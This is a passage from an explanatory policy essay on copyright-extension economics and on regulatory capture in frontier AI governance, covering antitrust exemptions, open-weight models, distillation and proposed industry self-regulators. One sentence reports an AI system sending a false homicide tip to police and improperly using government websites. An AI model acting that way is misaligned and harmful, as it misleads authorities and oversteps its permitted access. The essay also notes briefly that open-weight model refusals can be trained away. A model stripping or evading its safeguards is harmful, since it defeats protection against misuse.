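The example overstates the extension's benefits, though, because new books take some sales from existing ones, and a book that is only just worth writing is probably less valuable than average. It also leaves out the burden on later creators, who may need permission from owners they cannot find. A documentary maker may have to negotiate with dozens of owners for a few seconds of film each. Liebowitz and Margolis gave no evidence that many writers would produce more if they earned slightly more. They argued only that nobody had the data to show that the extension was inefficient.

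They accepted that a retroactive extension produces no new works, but defended it as a way to manage old ones. The heirs of Dr. Seuss had told the Supreme Court about *The Grinch*, a 2000 film that cost over $125 million. A studio might not take that risk if the character could appear in pornography or cigarette advertisements just before the release. Some works also lose their appeal when too many copies exist, which is one reason artists number their prints and promise not to make more.

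This may be true of a few famous characters, but it is a weak reason to extend every copyright. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves note that studios make expensive films from public domain works, and they leave open whether those films are fewer or worse. Trademark law already protects some characters from misuse. The 1998 Act also extended the copyrights of old works that have no active manager, which is most of them.

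Liebowitz and Margolis also thought Akerlof and colleagues had exaggerated how much a longer copyright term would hinder later creators. Ideas are free to use, so anyone may write about a man who returns to earth to earn his angel's wings, as in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Fair use can also permit a lot of borrowing. Alice Randall retold *Gone with the Wind* from the viewpoint of its Black characters. The copyright owners sued, but an appeals court let her publish. These exceptions help later creators, although Randall had to go to court to use them. They didn't help Eldred, who wanted to republish whole books.

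Liebowitz and Margolis showed that successful books last longer than the average book. Of 236 titles from the 1920s, mostly ones that had attracted reviews, 41 percent were still in print after 58 years, as were 54 percent of the bestsellers among them. Most books never sell much, so low renewal rates are weak evidence about the few that earn most of the money. But the longer life of successful books cannot raise the economists' figure above 0.33 percent, because they had already assumed that a book would earn as much in its hundredth year as in its first.

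Their reply therefore leaves some doubt about longer copyright for new works. For existing works, it replaces the incentive argument with a claim about good management that needs testing.

### Basic copyright encouraged new operas

The effects of modern copyright laws are hard to measure. Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, point out that copyright usually changes because someone lobbied for it, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Modern terms are also so long that the only old works still on sale without copyright are unusually durable ones. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which war or a drafting accident changed the law.

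French rule brought copyright to some Italian states earlier than others, depending on when Napoleon won his battles. In *Copyrights and Creativity*, Giorcelli and Moser (2020) compared opera production in states with and without copyright. States that adopted it produced significantly more new operas. Their operas were also better, judged by their success at the time and by how long they lasted. Because the timing of the laws depended on battles rather than on composers, this result is much more convincing than a comparison between countries that chose their own laws.

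Extending copyright in operas beyond the composer's life brought no benefit. This counts against the idea that many creators would produce more if they were paid slightly more, although opera in one country may not be a good guide to novels or films.

Counting works can also be misleading. *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship* (MacGarvie and Moser, 2015) cites research on Giuseppe Verdi, who used copyright to become rich and then wrote less. He wrote fourteen operas in the 1840s, seven in the 1850s and two in the 1860s. But *Rigoletto* and *La Traviata* date from the 1850s, and *Aida* came later still. Copyright may have let him spend more time on each opera.

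### Late extensions mostly moved money

Britain's 1814 Act lengthened copyright for some books more than others. A book whose author had died within 14 years of publication went from 14 years to 28. Authors who lived past those 14 years already had 28, and gained only if they survived longer than that. Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018), in *Dead poets' property*, used this difference, which Parliament had not intended, and found that books cost roughly 50 percent more when their copyright doubled. With longer copyright, publishers could sell an expensive edition to eager or wealthy readers first and make everyone else wait longer for a cheap one.

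Authors who had already died could not write more in return for longer copyright. A publisher might pay a living author slightly more if copyright lasted longer after an early death. But for books already on sale, the higher price moved money from readers to copyright owners and left some readers without the books.

In 1942, the United States weakened copyright on German science books. Its wartime Book Republication Program let American publishers reprint them without the owners' permission. Biasi and Moser studied 334 of these books, 274 in chemistry and 60 in mathematics. Their average price fell by 25 percent. A multivolume handbook of biological methods, for example, fell from $128 to $84.50.

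Biasi and Moser then counted how often later scientists cited the books. Because American science was growing quickly, citations might have risen anyway, so they compared English-language citations with citations by scientists writing in other languages, who did not benefit directly from the American reprints. They also compared the German books with similar Swiss ones, which American publishers could not reprint because Switzerland was neutral. English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by 67 percent relative to these comparisons. This was an increase of about 0.2 citations per book each year, according to the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021).

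By 1956, the reprints had also reached both rich and poor libraries, while the Swiss books remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. The number of new mathematics doctorates grew faster at universities within 25 miles of a reprinted book than at those further away. The effect was larger in mathematics than in chemistry, probably because mathematicians need little besides books, while chemists also need laboratories.

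This is strong evidence that high prices can slow later research, but not that every long copyright does. The average book in the program was only five years old in 1944, and more people want to use cutting-edge science than most novels from the 1920s. The program also didn't test how authors would respond if they expected governments to cancel their copyrights regularly.

*How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared* (Heald, 2014) reports that a random sample of 2,266 fiction titles that Amazon was selling as new copies included more from the 1880s than from the 1980s. Books from before 1923, which were then in the public domain, made up 72 percent of the editions.

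Some of this gap arises because several publishers can sell the same public-domain book. According to *The Hole in Our Collective Memory* in The Atlantic, Heald corrected for this by dividing the number of public-domain editions by four, the median number per title. After this correction, books from most of the twentieth century were still scarce. Without copyright, Heald would have expected availability to fall smoothly with age, but The American Conservative noted that it dropped where the public domain ended.

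Illusion of More, a blog that defends copyright, argues in *Don't Blame Disposability on Copyright* that random sampling may still favor books with many editions, and that publishers brought out more short-lived books in the 1980s. These are fair objections to the exact figures, but they do not easily explain a drop around 1923. Wolters Kluwer's *What happens when books enter the public domain?* points out a more basic limit: Heald's method compares different books of different ages in one country, not the same book with and without copyright.

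There may also be little demand for the missing books, a question Heald took up in a later paper, as Jotwell reports. If so, the public loses little, but the owners gain little from the extra years of copyright. The extension then just inconveniences the occasional scholar or filmmaker who wants to use one of the books.

Heald found a smaller effect for music than for books. Old hits were widely available on iTunes and YouTube, although films used three times as many public-domain songs aged 60 to 80 years as copyrighted songs of the same age. Heald suggests that two court cases about old contracts may explain the difference between music and books. In one, the court read a music license broadly enough to cover home video. In the other, the court held that a publisher's right to print a novel as a book did not include e-books. A publisher that wants to sell an old novel electronically may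 therefore have to negotiate with the author's heirs first.

These studies help to settle whether the 1998 Act harmed the public interest, a part of Carpenter and Moss's test that the Act's history left open. Supporters argued in public mainly that longer copyright encourages creation, but even the economists' critics agree that this argument fails for existing works. The remaining arguments for extending copyright in those works are preservation, better management of old works, and the extra royalties that American owners collect from Europeans. Akerlof and colleagues did not estimate those royalties, but noted that they do not lower the prices Americans pay.

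The retroactive extension therefore probably left the public worse off than no extension would have, which would make it strong capture if the industry caused it. This conclusion doesn't apply to copyright as a whole, because the evidence from Italian operas suggests that basic protection leads to works that would not otherwise exist.

### Contracts decide how much reaches creators

Extending a copyright makes it more valuable, but the creator may have sold it decades earlier. MacGarvie and Moser studied what British publishers paid for 207 works of fiction by 105 authors from 1800 to 1829. Longman, one of the largest publishers of the period, was involved in 133 of them. The median inflation-adjusted payment nearly doubled, from £84 through 1814 to £166 afterward.

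The 1814 Act probably explains only a small part of this increase. The median author was 43 and could expect to live about 29 more years, so the new lifetime term added roughly one year to the existing 28. Even for an author certain to die within 14 years, doubling the term would have raised the copyright's value by only 39 percent, assuming 7 percent interest and constant annual revenue. MacGarvie and Moser compare payments before and after the Act without a control group, and the market for novels was changing. Walter Scott, for example, published his first novel in 1814 and became very popular.

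The payments are better evidence of how contracts divide the money. After 1814, the median payment to authors who sold their copyright for a lump sum rose from £112 to £362. The median income of authors who only took a share of the profits, usually half, stayed at about £47.

Publishers offered popular authors cash in advance for their copyrights, while other authors shared the profits and the risk, and often received little. In 1827, for example, Longman told the novelist Anna Bray that her last book had not sold well enough for the firm to buy the copyright of her next one, and offered to divide the profits instead. Scott averaged £2,444 per title after 1814, more than six times as much as other authors with lump-sum contracts. For comparison, a working man earned about £24 in 1800.

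Modern musicians' incomes are also uneven. MacGarvie and Moser cite a 2011 survey of about 5,000 American musicians by the law professor Peter DiCola. On average, respondents got 12 percent of their revenue from copyright-related sources, but composers in the top income bracket got 68 percent. Stronger copyright is therefore worth most to musicians who already earn the most. The average included music teachers and performers who may not own copyrights, so it does not show that lower-income composers are indifferent to copyright.

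The old contract matters even more when an extension is retroactive. A publisher offering to buy a new book can take the longer term into account, but a writer who sold a copyright outright in 1940 has nothing left to bargain with in 1998, unless the law returns some rights. Songwriters benefit if they kept the copyright or if their contracts pay royalties for as long as the song earns money. The songwriters who testified for the 1998 Act may therefore have been right about their own families but not typical of creators.

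Europe's 2011 law extending copyright in sound recordings by 20 years required record companies to set aside a fifth of the extra revenue for session musicians. These musicians usually receive one fee for a recording and no royalties, so most would have gained nothing from the extension without that share. The companies kept the other four-fifths and paid featured performers from it according to their contracts.

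## What safety rules do the leading AI companies want, and what would they gain?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke their licences. He added that smaller companies and open-source projects should be left alone. Licensing is the kind of rule that worried Stigler most. Congress never created the agency, and by late 2026 the leading companies disagreed about whether anyone should be able to stop them from releasing a model.

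### What each company proposes

Anthropic asks for the strictest rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a safety certificate before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified outsider would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Until 2025, Anthropic had asked mainly for disclosure rules. Amodei says nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so stricter laws would probably have missed them.

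In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, Amodei proposed principles for a law. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as an employee, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

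OpenAI now wants less than it did in 2023. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI wants to build up an existing federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into the government's main testing body, but does not say whether that office should be able to stop a release. OpenAI also wants every state law to require a public safety plan, incident reports and independent audits, as an interim step toward a national standard.

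In a 2023 paper, Microsoft proposed a regulator that would license the most capable models and the data centers that train them, though the company's position may have changed since. Google suggests an industry-funded regulator under government supervision. Meta rejects any review before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, and warns that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month".

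### Who would pay, and who would be spared

| Rule | Who would bear the cost | Who would be spared | The safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests and power to block a release (Anthropic) | Frontier developers, especially those that publish their parameters | Developers below the compute threshold | Testers may find a dangerous ability before criminals can use it |
| Coordinated slowdown (Anthropic) | Customers, and companies trying to catch up | Companies already ahead, and any that stay out | Safety work gets time to catch up |
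| Federal tests and state audits (OpenAI) | Taxpayers and frontier developers | Developers that would fail a binding test | Officials learn what models can do |
| Licences for models and data centers (Microsoft, 2023) | New developers and small data center operators | Large cloud companies with compliance staff | Large data centers are hard to hide |
| Access during training, no review before release (Meta) | The public, if a dangerous model gets out | All developers, especially late ones | Agencies can prepare without slowing American companies |

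Testing costs roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so it could protect incumbents as drug trials do. The compute threshold should prevent this at first. Suppose testing costs $10 million and the cheapest training run above the threshold costs $500 million. Testing then adds 2 percent, which hardly matters to anyone who can afford the run. But as chips improve, the same computation might cost $50 million a few years later. Testing would then add 20 percent, and the rule would apply to companies that lawmakers meant to spare. Lawmakers could raise the threshold, but better training methods may by then have made smaller runs just as dangerous.

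A startup with only one model might also run out of money if its release were blocked, while a company with several models on sale could wait. But Anthropic's own models would be among the first that the government could block, whereas no copyright extension ever put the owner's own books at risk.

The gains from a slowdown are harder to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that bound every company might preserve Anthropic's lead, but Anthropic would lose that lead if it were the only one bound. If Meta is behind, it has the opposite interest, since a pause would keep it behind.

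Microsoft's proposal suits a company that runs large data centers, and OpenAI's would let it keep releasing models while the government tests them. All these positions fit the companies' commercial interests fairly well. Carpenter and Moss would not accept this as proof of regulatory capture, and a company may sincerely prefer a safety policy that also benefits it.

### Permission to slow down together

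American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Courts condemn the most blatant agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering the reasons for them. They judge other agreements by a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Public safety counts for little under either approach. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

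AI companies that agreed to hold back their models might get the same answer. Their lawyers therefore discourage even some conversations about security, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. One subject is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to copy some of its abilities cheaply. The Frontier Model Forum is a safety group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept the members from discussing how to counter distillation.

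On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information and help each other address AI risks listed in the bill, including theft or distillation by countries such as China, use of AI to help build weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of control over AI. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department.

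*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists the bill's supporters, which include Google, two technology trade associations and several safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The Law Reform Institute, which had drafted its own proposal the year before, advised the sponsors. Authors from the institute wrote Just Security's article, so it is an informed account by people who helped with the bill.

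*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defense bill earlier that year. Congress has to pass that bill, so adding a provision to it is a convenient way to enact the provision without much debate. Record companies used a satellite television law the same way in 1999. AI antitrust exemptions became a far more prominent subject in September, when Amodei asked for permission to coordinate.

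### The cartel objection

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In his view, the regulations would keep out competitors and the exemption would make this worse (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson said he was speaking for himself, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

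An example shows why they are worried. Suppose three companies each spend $10 billion on a new model every six months, mostly to stop customers from leaving for the other two. If they agree to release only one model a year, each keeps its customers and saves $10 billion annually. Customers wait longer for new models, and the companies get six more months to test each one. Companies could sign the same agreement to limit competition or to improve safety, so its terms would not reveal their motive.

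Just Security replies that safety is a collective action problem. A company that spends an extra three months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, so each hurries even if all would prefer to wait. A cartel would also be hard to keep together. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, compares the idea to the oil exporters' group that limits production, and thinks technology executives are too competitive for such an arrangement. Zuckerberg does not want to join one. But a safety pact would also achieve less if Meta and the Chinese labs stayed out.

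The bill's defenders also point to its safeguards. If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that its purpose, except for an "insubstantial part", was safety. If it couldn't, ordinary antitrust law would apply, which lets private plaintiffs win three times their losses. This should deter some abuse.

The safeguards are weakest for agreed delays, which carry the greatest risk of a cartel. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the public could not see the notices. If the companies proved their purpose, the department could stop a delay only by showing that it was likely to increase the risks from AI. The department could not object that the delay harmed customers too much. The bill has no sunset clause and sets no limit on how long a delay may last.

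Supporters said the bill kept the rules against price-fixing and dividing up markets fully intact, but the clause that names those offenses, along with boycotts, applies only to the exemption for sharing information. An agreement on prices would still be illegal, because it would not delay or limit AI. However, the exemption for delays and limits covers "artificial intelligence" in general, not just the companies' own models. Read literally, it might let two cloud companies agree not to host a rival's open-weight model, if they could prove their only reason was safety. Extending the clause's terms on boycotts and market division to this exemption would remove much of the danger, though the drafters would still have to leave room for genuine safety pacts.

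Other ways to coordinate would require less trust in the companies. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. The Chamber is a business lobby, though it chose contributors with different politics. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state could authorize coordination without Congress. Courts normally accept that kind of protection from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises the companies, which is more than the Senate bill requires.

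According to Just Security, however, agency guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

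Congress could also impose a slowdown itself, but it might take years to pass such a law, and Amodei and the bill's supporters think the danger could arrive sooner. Companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other, so they would need no exemption, and lawmakers would have to defend the decision publicly. One of the Chamber's experts prefers regulation partly for this reason. There is therefore a much better case for letting companies share information about attacks than for letting them decide privately how long everyone else should wait.

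### Open-weight models

A developer that keeps its model's parameters private can charge for every use, but anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American labs are warning about AI risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models cut into their business. Restrictions on those models would probably let American companies charge more.

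Open-weight models also pose a real safety problem, because nobody can block misuse of a model running on a user's own computer. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but Just Security notes that users can cheaply train the refusals away. A distilled copy may also gain the original's abilities without its safeguards.

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defenses. Such a head start lasts only until an open-weight model is as good at finding flaws. Meserole testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six, partly because of distillation. He represents the companies that want protection from distillation, but the UK's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, also found that open-weight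 models were catching up in cyber capabilities. It put the gap at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

Amodei's proposed rules would affect open-weight models more than any others, though his list doesn't mention them. The rules would require developers of advanced models to protect their weights from theft, which makes little sense for a developer that publishes them. They would also let the government reverse a release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. And if users can remove a model's safeguards, a careful tester would have to evaluate the model without those safeguards. A strict version of these rules could prevent American companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models.

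Such rules would not stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model abroad. Congress could ban American companies from using it, but criminals could still download it. The ban would mostly affect law-abiding businesses, which would have to buy something more expensive, and researchers who want to examine a model directly. It would reduce the danger only if it prevented capable models from appearing or delayed them long enough for defenders to prepare.

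This is why much of the effort has gone into stopping distillation. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from the office of Senator Adam Schiff, reports that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. White House official Michael Kratsios has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model.

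In October members of Congress from both parties proposed federal guidance on such attacks. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, quotes one sponsor as saying that it is "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead, and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. This is the usual argument for copyright. It may be a good reason to protect the investment, but it has nothing to do with safety. It is also awkward for AI companies, which generally maintain that they may train their models on other people's published work without permission. They can reply that, unlike distillation attackers, they do not need thousands of fake accounts to get access to the material.

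The two reasons lead to different rules. A distilled model that only writes good customer service emails costs the original developer money but endangers nobody. A safety rule would leave it alone but restrict a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, however its developer trained it. The Schiff–Banks bill combines both kinds of rule. Its safety rule covers unauthorized distillation by anyone if it creates a substantial risk of one of the listed harms. But the bill also covers unauthorized distillation for the benefit of China or another listed country, whether or not the copied abilities are dangerous.

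American companies are divided on open weights too. Google joined a July 2026 statement supporting open weights, and Microsoft acknowledges a tension between security and openness, as Pielemeier and colleagues found.

### Where the money goes

Companies spend a great deal of money opposing strict AI rules. In 2025 the industry's main goal in Washington was to stop states from regulating AI. Microsoft and Meta made this a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). A second attempt failed that December, disappointing Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, the Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Anthropic had opposed the first attempt, Quartz noted.

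Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta's total covers many subjects besides AI, so the gap in spending on AI lobbying is smaller.

Campaign money was also uneven early in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which prefers light national rules to state ones, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta committed about $65 million to its own political groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and hoped to raise up to $75 million. Even if it reached that goal, Leading the Future and Meta's groups together would have had about two and a half times as much. These sums predate the last months of the campaign, and Amodei has since promised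 "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses.

Most of the money in these figures supports weaker rules, which Carpenter and Moss think is the more common aim of industry influence. That does not fit the view that the whole industry is spending to create barriers to entry. OpenAI is hard to classify because it supports audits and incident reports, while its president funds a group that opposes many state rules.

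The critics have interests of their own. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a smaller company that sells AI models to businesses. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Gomez called the safety campaign a disguised scheme against competition that would let dominant labs write the standards. He may be right, but Cohere might have to meet those standards too.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks is a venture capitalist, and ethics waivers had let him work on AI policy while he still held some technology investments. He also led the December attempt to block state laws.

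In September 2026 the investor Joe Lonsdale said that Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing something "very dangerous" and warned of an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His warning is more credible than Gomez's because he owns a stake in Anthropic and might profit if it gained a protected market. But he also invests in many other technology companies and was an early backer of Leading the Future.

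### How much does sincerity prove?

The leaders of the Stationers' Company were probably sincere about wanting good order, but they also profited from the licensing they demanded. A company can therefore be sincere about a rule without the rule being good. Its sincerity still affects how far it can be trusted to use its own judgment, for example in deciding when an antitrust exemption applies.

Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 people at American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. O'Callahan, who signed the letter, vouches for the sincerity of the signatories he knows in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He suspects that people allege ulterior motives partly because they would find it frightening if the signatories were sincere. Many employees of AI companies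 own shares, so they are not neutral. Still, it is hard to believe that so many people at competing companies signed mainly to exclude rivals, especially as they did not ask for a licence or a monopoly.

Anthropic has also acted on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company continued smaller experiments during the delay.

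Six weeks could matter a good deal to a company whose customers can switch to a rival. But the loss could also be modest, because computers not training a new model can serve paying customers, and the announcement helped Anthropic argue for rules that would bind its competitors.

The delay is some evidence of sincerity, since a company that only wanted barriers to entry didn't need to hold itself back first. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published what the delay cost. The public may gain little if one company pauses while its rivals keep training, which is an argument for a rule that binds them all.

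## Would an industry-funded AI regulator serve the public or its members?

Printers and booksellers ran the Stationers' Company, which made and enforced the rules for English printing. In 2026 several AI companies and some Trump administration officials took up a modern version, a self-regulatory organization for frontier AI. The industry funds such an organization, which makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency's supervision.

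The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how it works. Every brokerage firm has to join before it can trade securities, and FINRA has more than 3,000 members. It writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the treatment of customers. It also inspects firms and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court.

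The SEC also has final authority over FINRA's rules. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes first need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA's $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's.

### From a law student's article to the White House

Thomas was a student at Harvard Law School when the article appeared in April. It proposed binding rules for every developer to solve the collective action problem that supporters of an antitrust exemption also describe. Anthropic had already dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors moved ahead, and OpenAI had cut its testing time.

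In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) linked to the article and proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, published an essay asking for a similar body that would test frontier models before release. According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), the body would also slow the whole industry if necessary.

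Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Such wide support among the companies could mean that the plan solves a problem they share, or that they expect to control the result.

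Days later, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a regulator of this kind (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The regulator would report to the SEC.

The government had been improvising until then. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company disable it, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests that neither the government nor the companies thought this approach was working.

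### What Trump and the companies agreed

The plan for a supervised regulator stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were instead planning their own body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays this from The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 but had not said how it would enforce anything.

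On September 29 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Musk, OpenAI's president, and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Each company is to set up internal controls, have an external auditor assess them, and create a board committee to review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee it. The accord left open whether its steps should one day become law.

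Trump then chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force. *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (Combs, 2026) points out that Clayton, a former SEC chair, knows the FINRA model well. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he may permit the industry to create a self-regulatory organization. The task force is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

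The voluntary system soon had a rule that the White House called compulsory. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had improperly interacted with government websites, the task force said that companies must report such incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, saw this as a striking claim of federal authority so soon after Trump had endorsed self-regulation.

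None of these steps created the regulator that Thomas, Google and Hassabis had described. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, but the accord sets no fines and gives no one the power to stop a release.

### How the proposed regulator would work

Thomas's second article, from July, gives the most detailed design. Google's paper and Hassabis's essay leave many of the same questions open, especially about enforcement.

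Hassabis wants the leading AI companies to fund the regulator. Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would make the regulator less dependent on any one developer. The law would set a minimum and a maximum charge, and the supervising agency would approve the budget.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want a stricter separation, in which the industry could fund shared testing equipment but only outside money could fund decisions about what counts as safe. They compare a regulator funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies of 2008, which earned their fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

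In April Thomas suggested giving every member company a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. By July the plan was for members to elect a smaller number of industry directors, with no company guaranteed a seat, and for independent directors to outnumber industry directors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

The method of choosing the independent directors is a weakness. A candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry directors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. Thomas wants directors the industry respects, but on a board with the same makeup as FINRA's, five of the ten industry directors could keep out anyone they considered too strict. The supervising agency could reject the board's choice, but it could not appoint a candidate the industry directors had blocked.

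Thomas would initially define members as companies that have a model trained with at least 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros), which only a handful of models on the market pass. Google accepts the same figure as a placeholder, and both want to replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas would have the supervising agency write that test, because established companies would want to draw the line where it suited them. Google would let either a federal standards agency or the FARO itself write it, so members could end up deciding who else must obey their rules.

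Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. An American company that wanted to offer an open-weight model would have to show that the model met American requirements, since the model's developer might have no reason to do so. These companies would answer to the supervising agency and have no role in the self-regulatory body. Hassabis, by contrast, wants the open-source community represented on the board.

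The regulator's technical staff would draft the tests, with help from employees on loan from member companies, and the board and the supervising agency would approve them. Thomas expects that members left to themselves would write just enough rules to satisfy the law. The supervising agency could therefore demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate.

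If a model scored above a set limit on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer would have to run further tests. If those results were poor, the developer would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. Thomas would apply the tests even to models that a company uses only internally. The regulator could require extra testing or closer monitoring, while the supervising agency would handle long suspensions and large fines.

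Google's version is less strict, at least at first. Auditors would check once a year whether a company had followed its own published safety plan. The company could respond to the findings and propose corrections before the report was finalized and sent confidentially to the FARO. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps criminals from learning about security flaws, but it would also make it hard for the public to tell whether the FARO had been lenient.

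A developer could appeal an adverse decision to the board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. A newcomer would therefore make its first appeal to a board on which its competitors held nearly half the seats.

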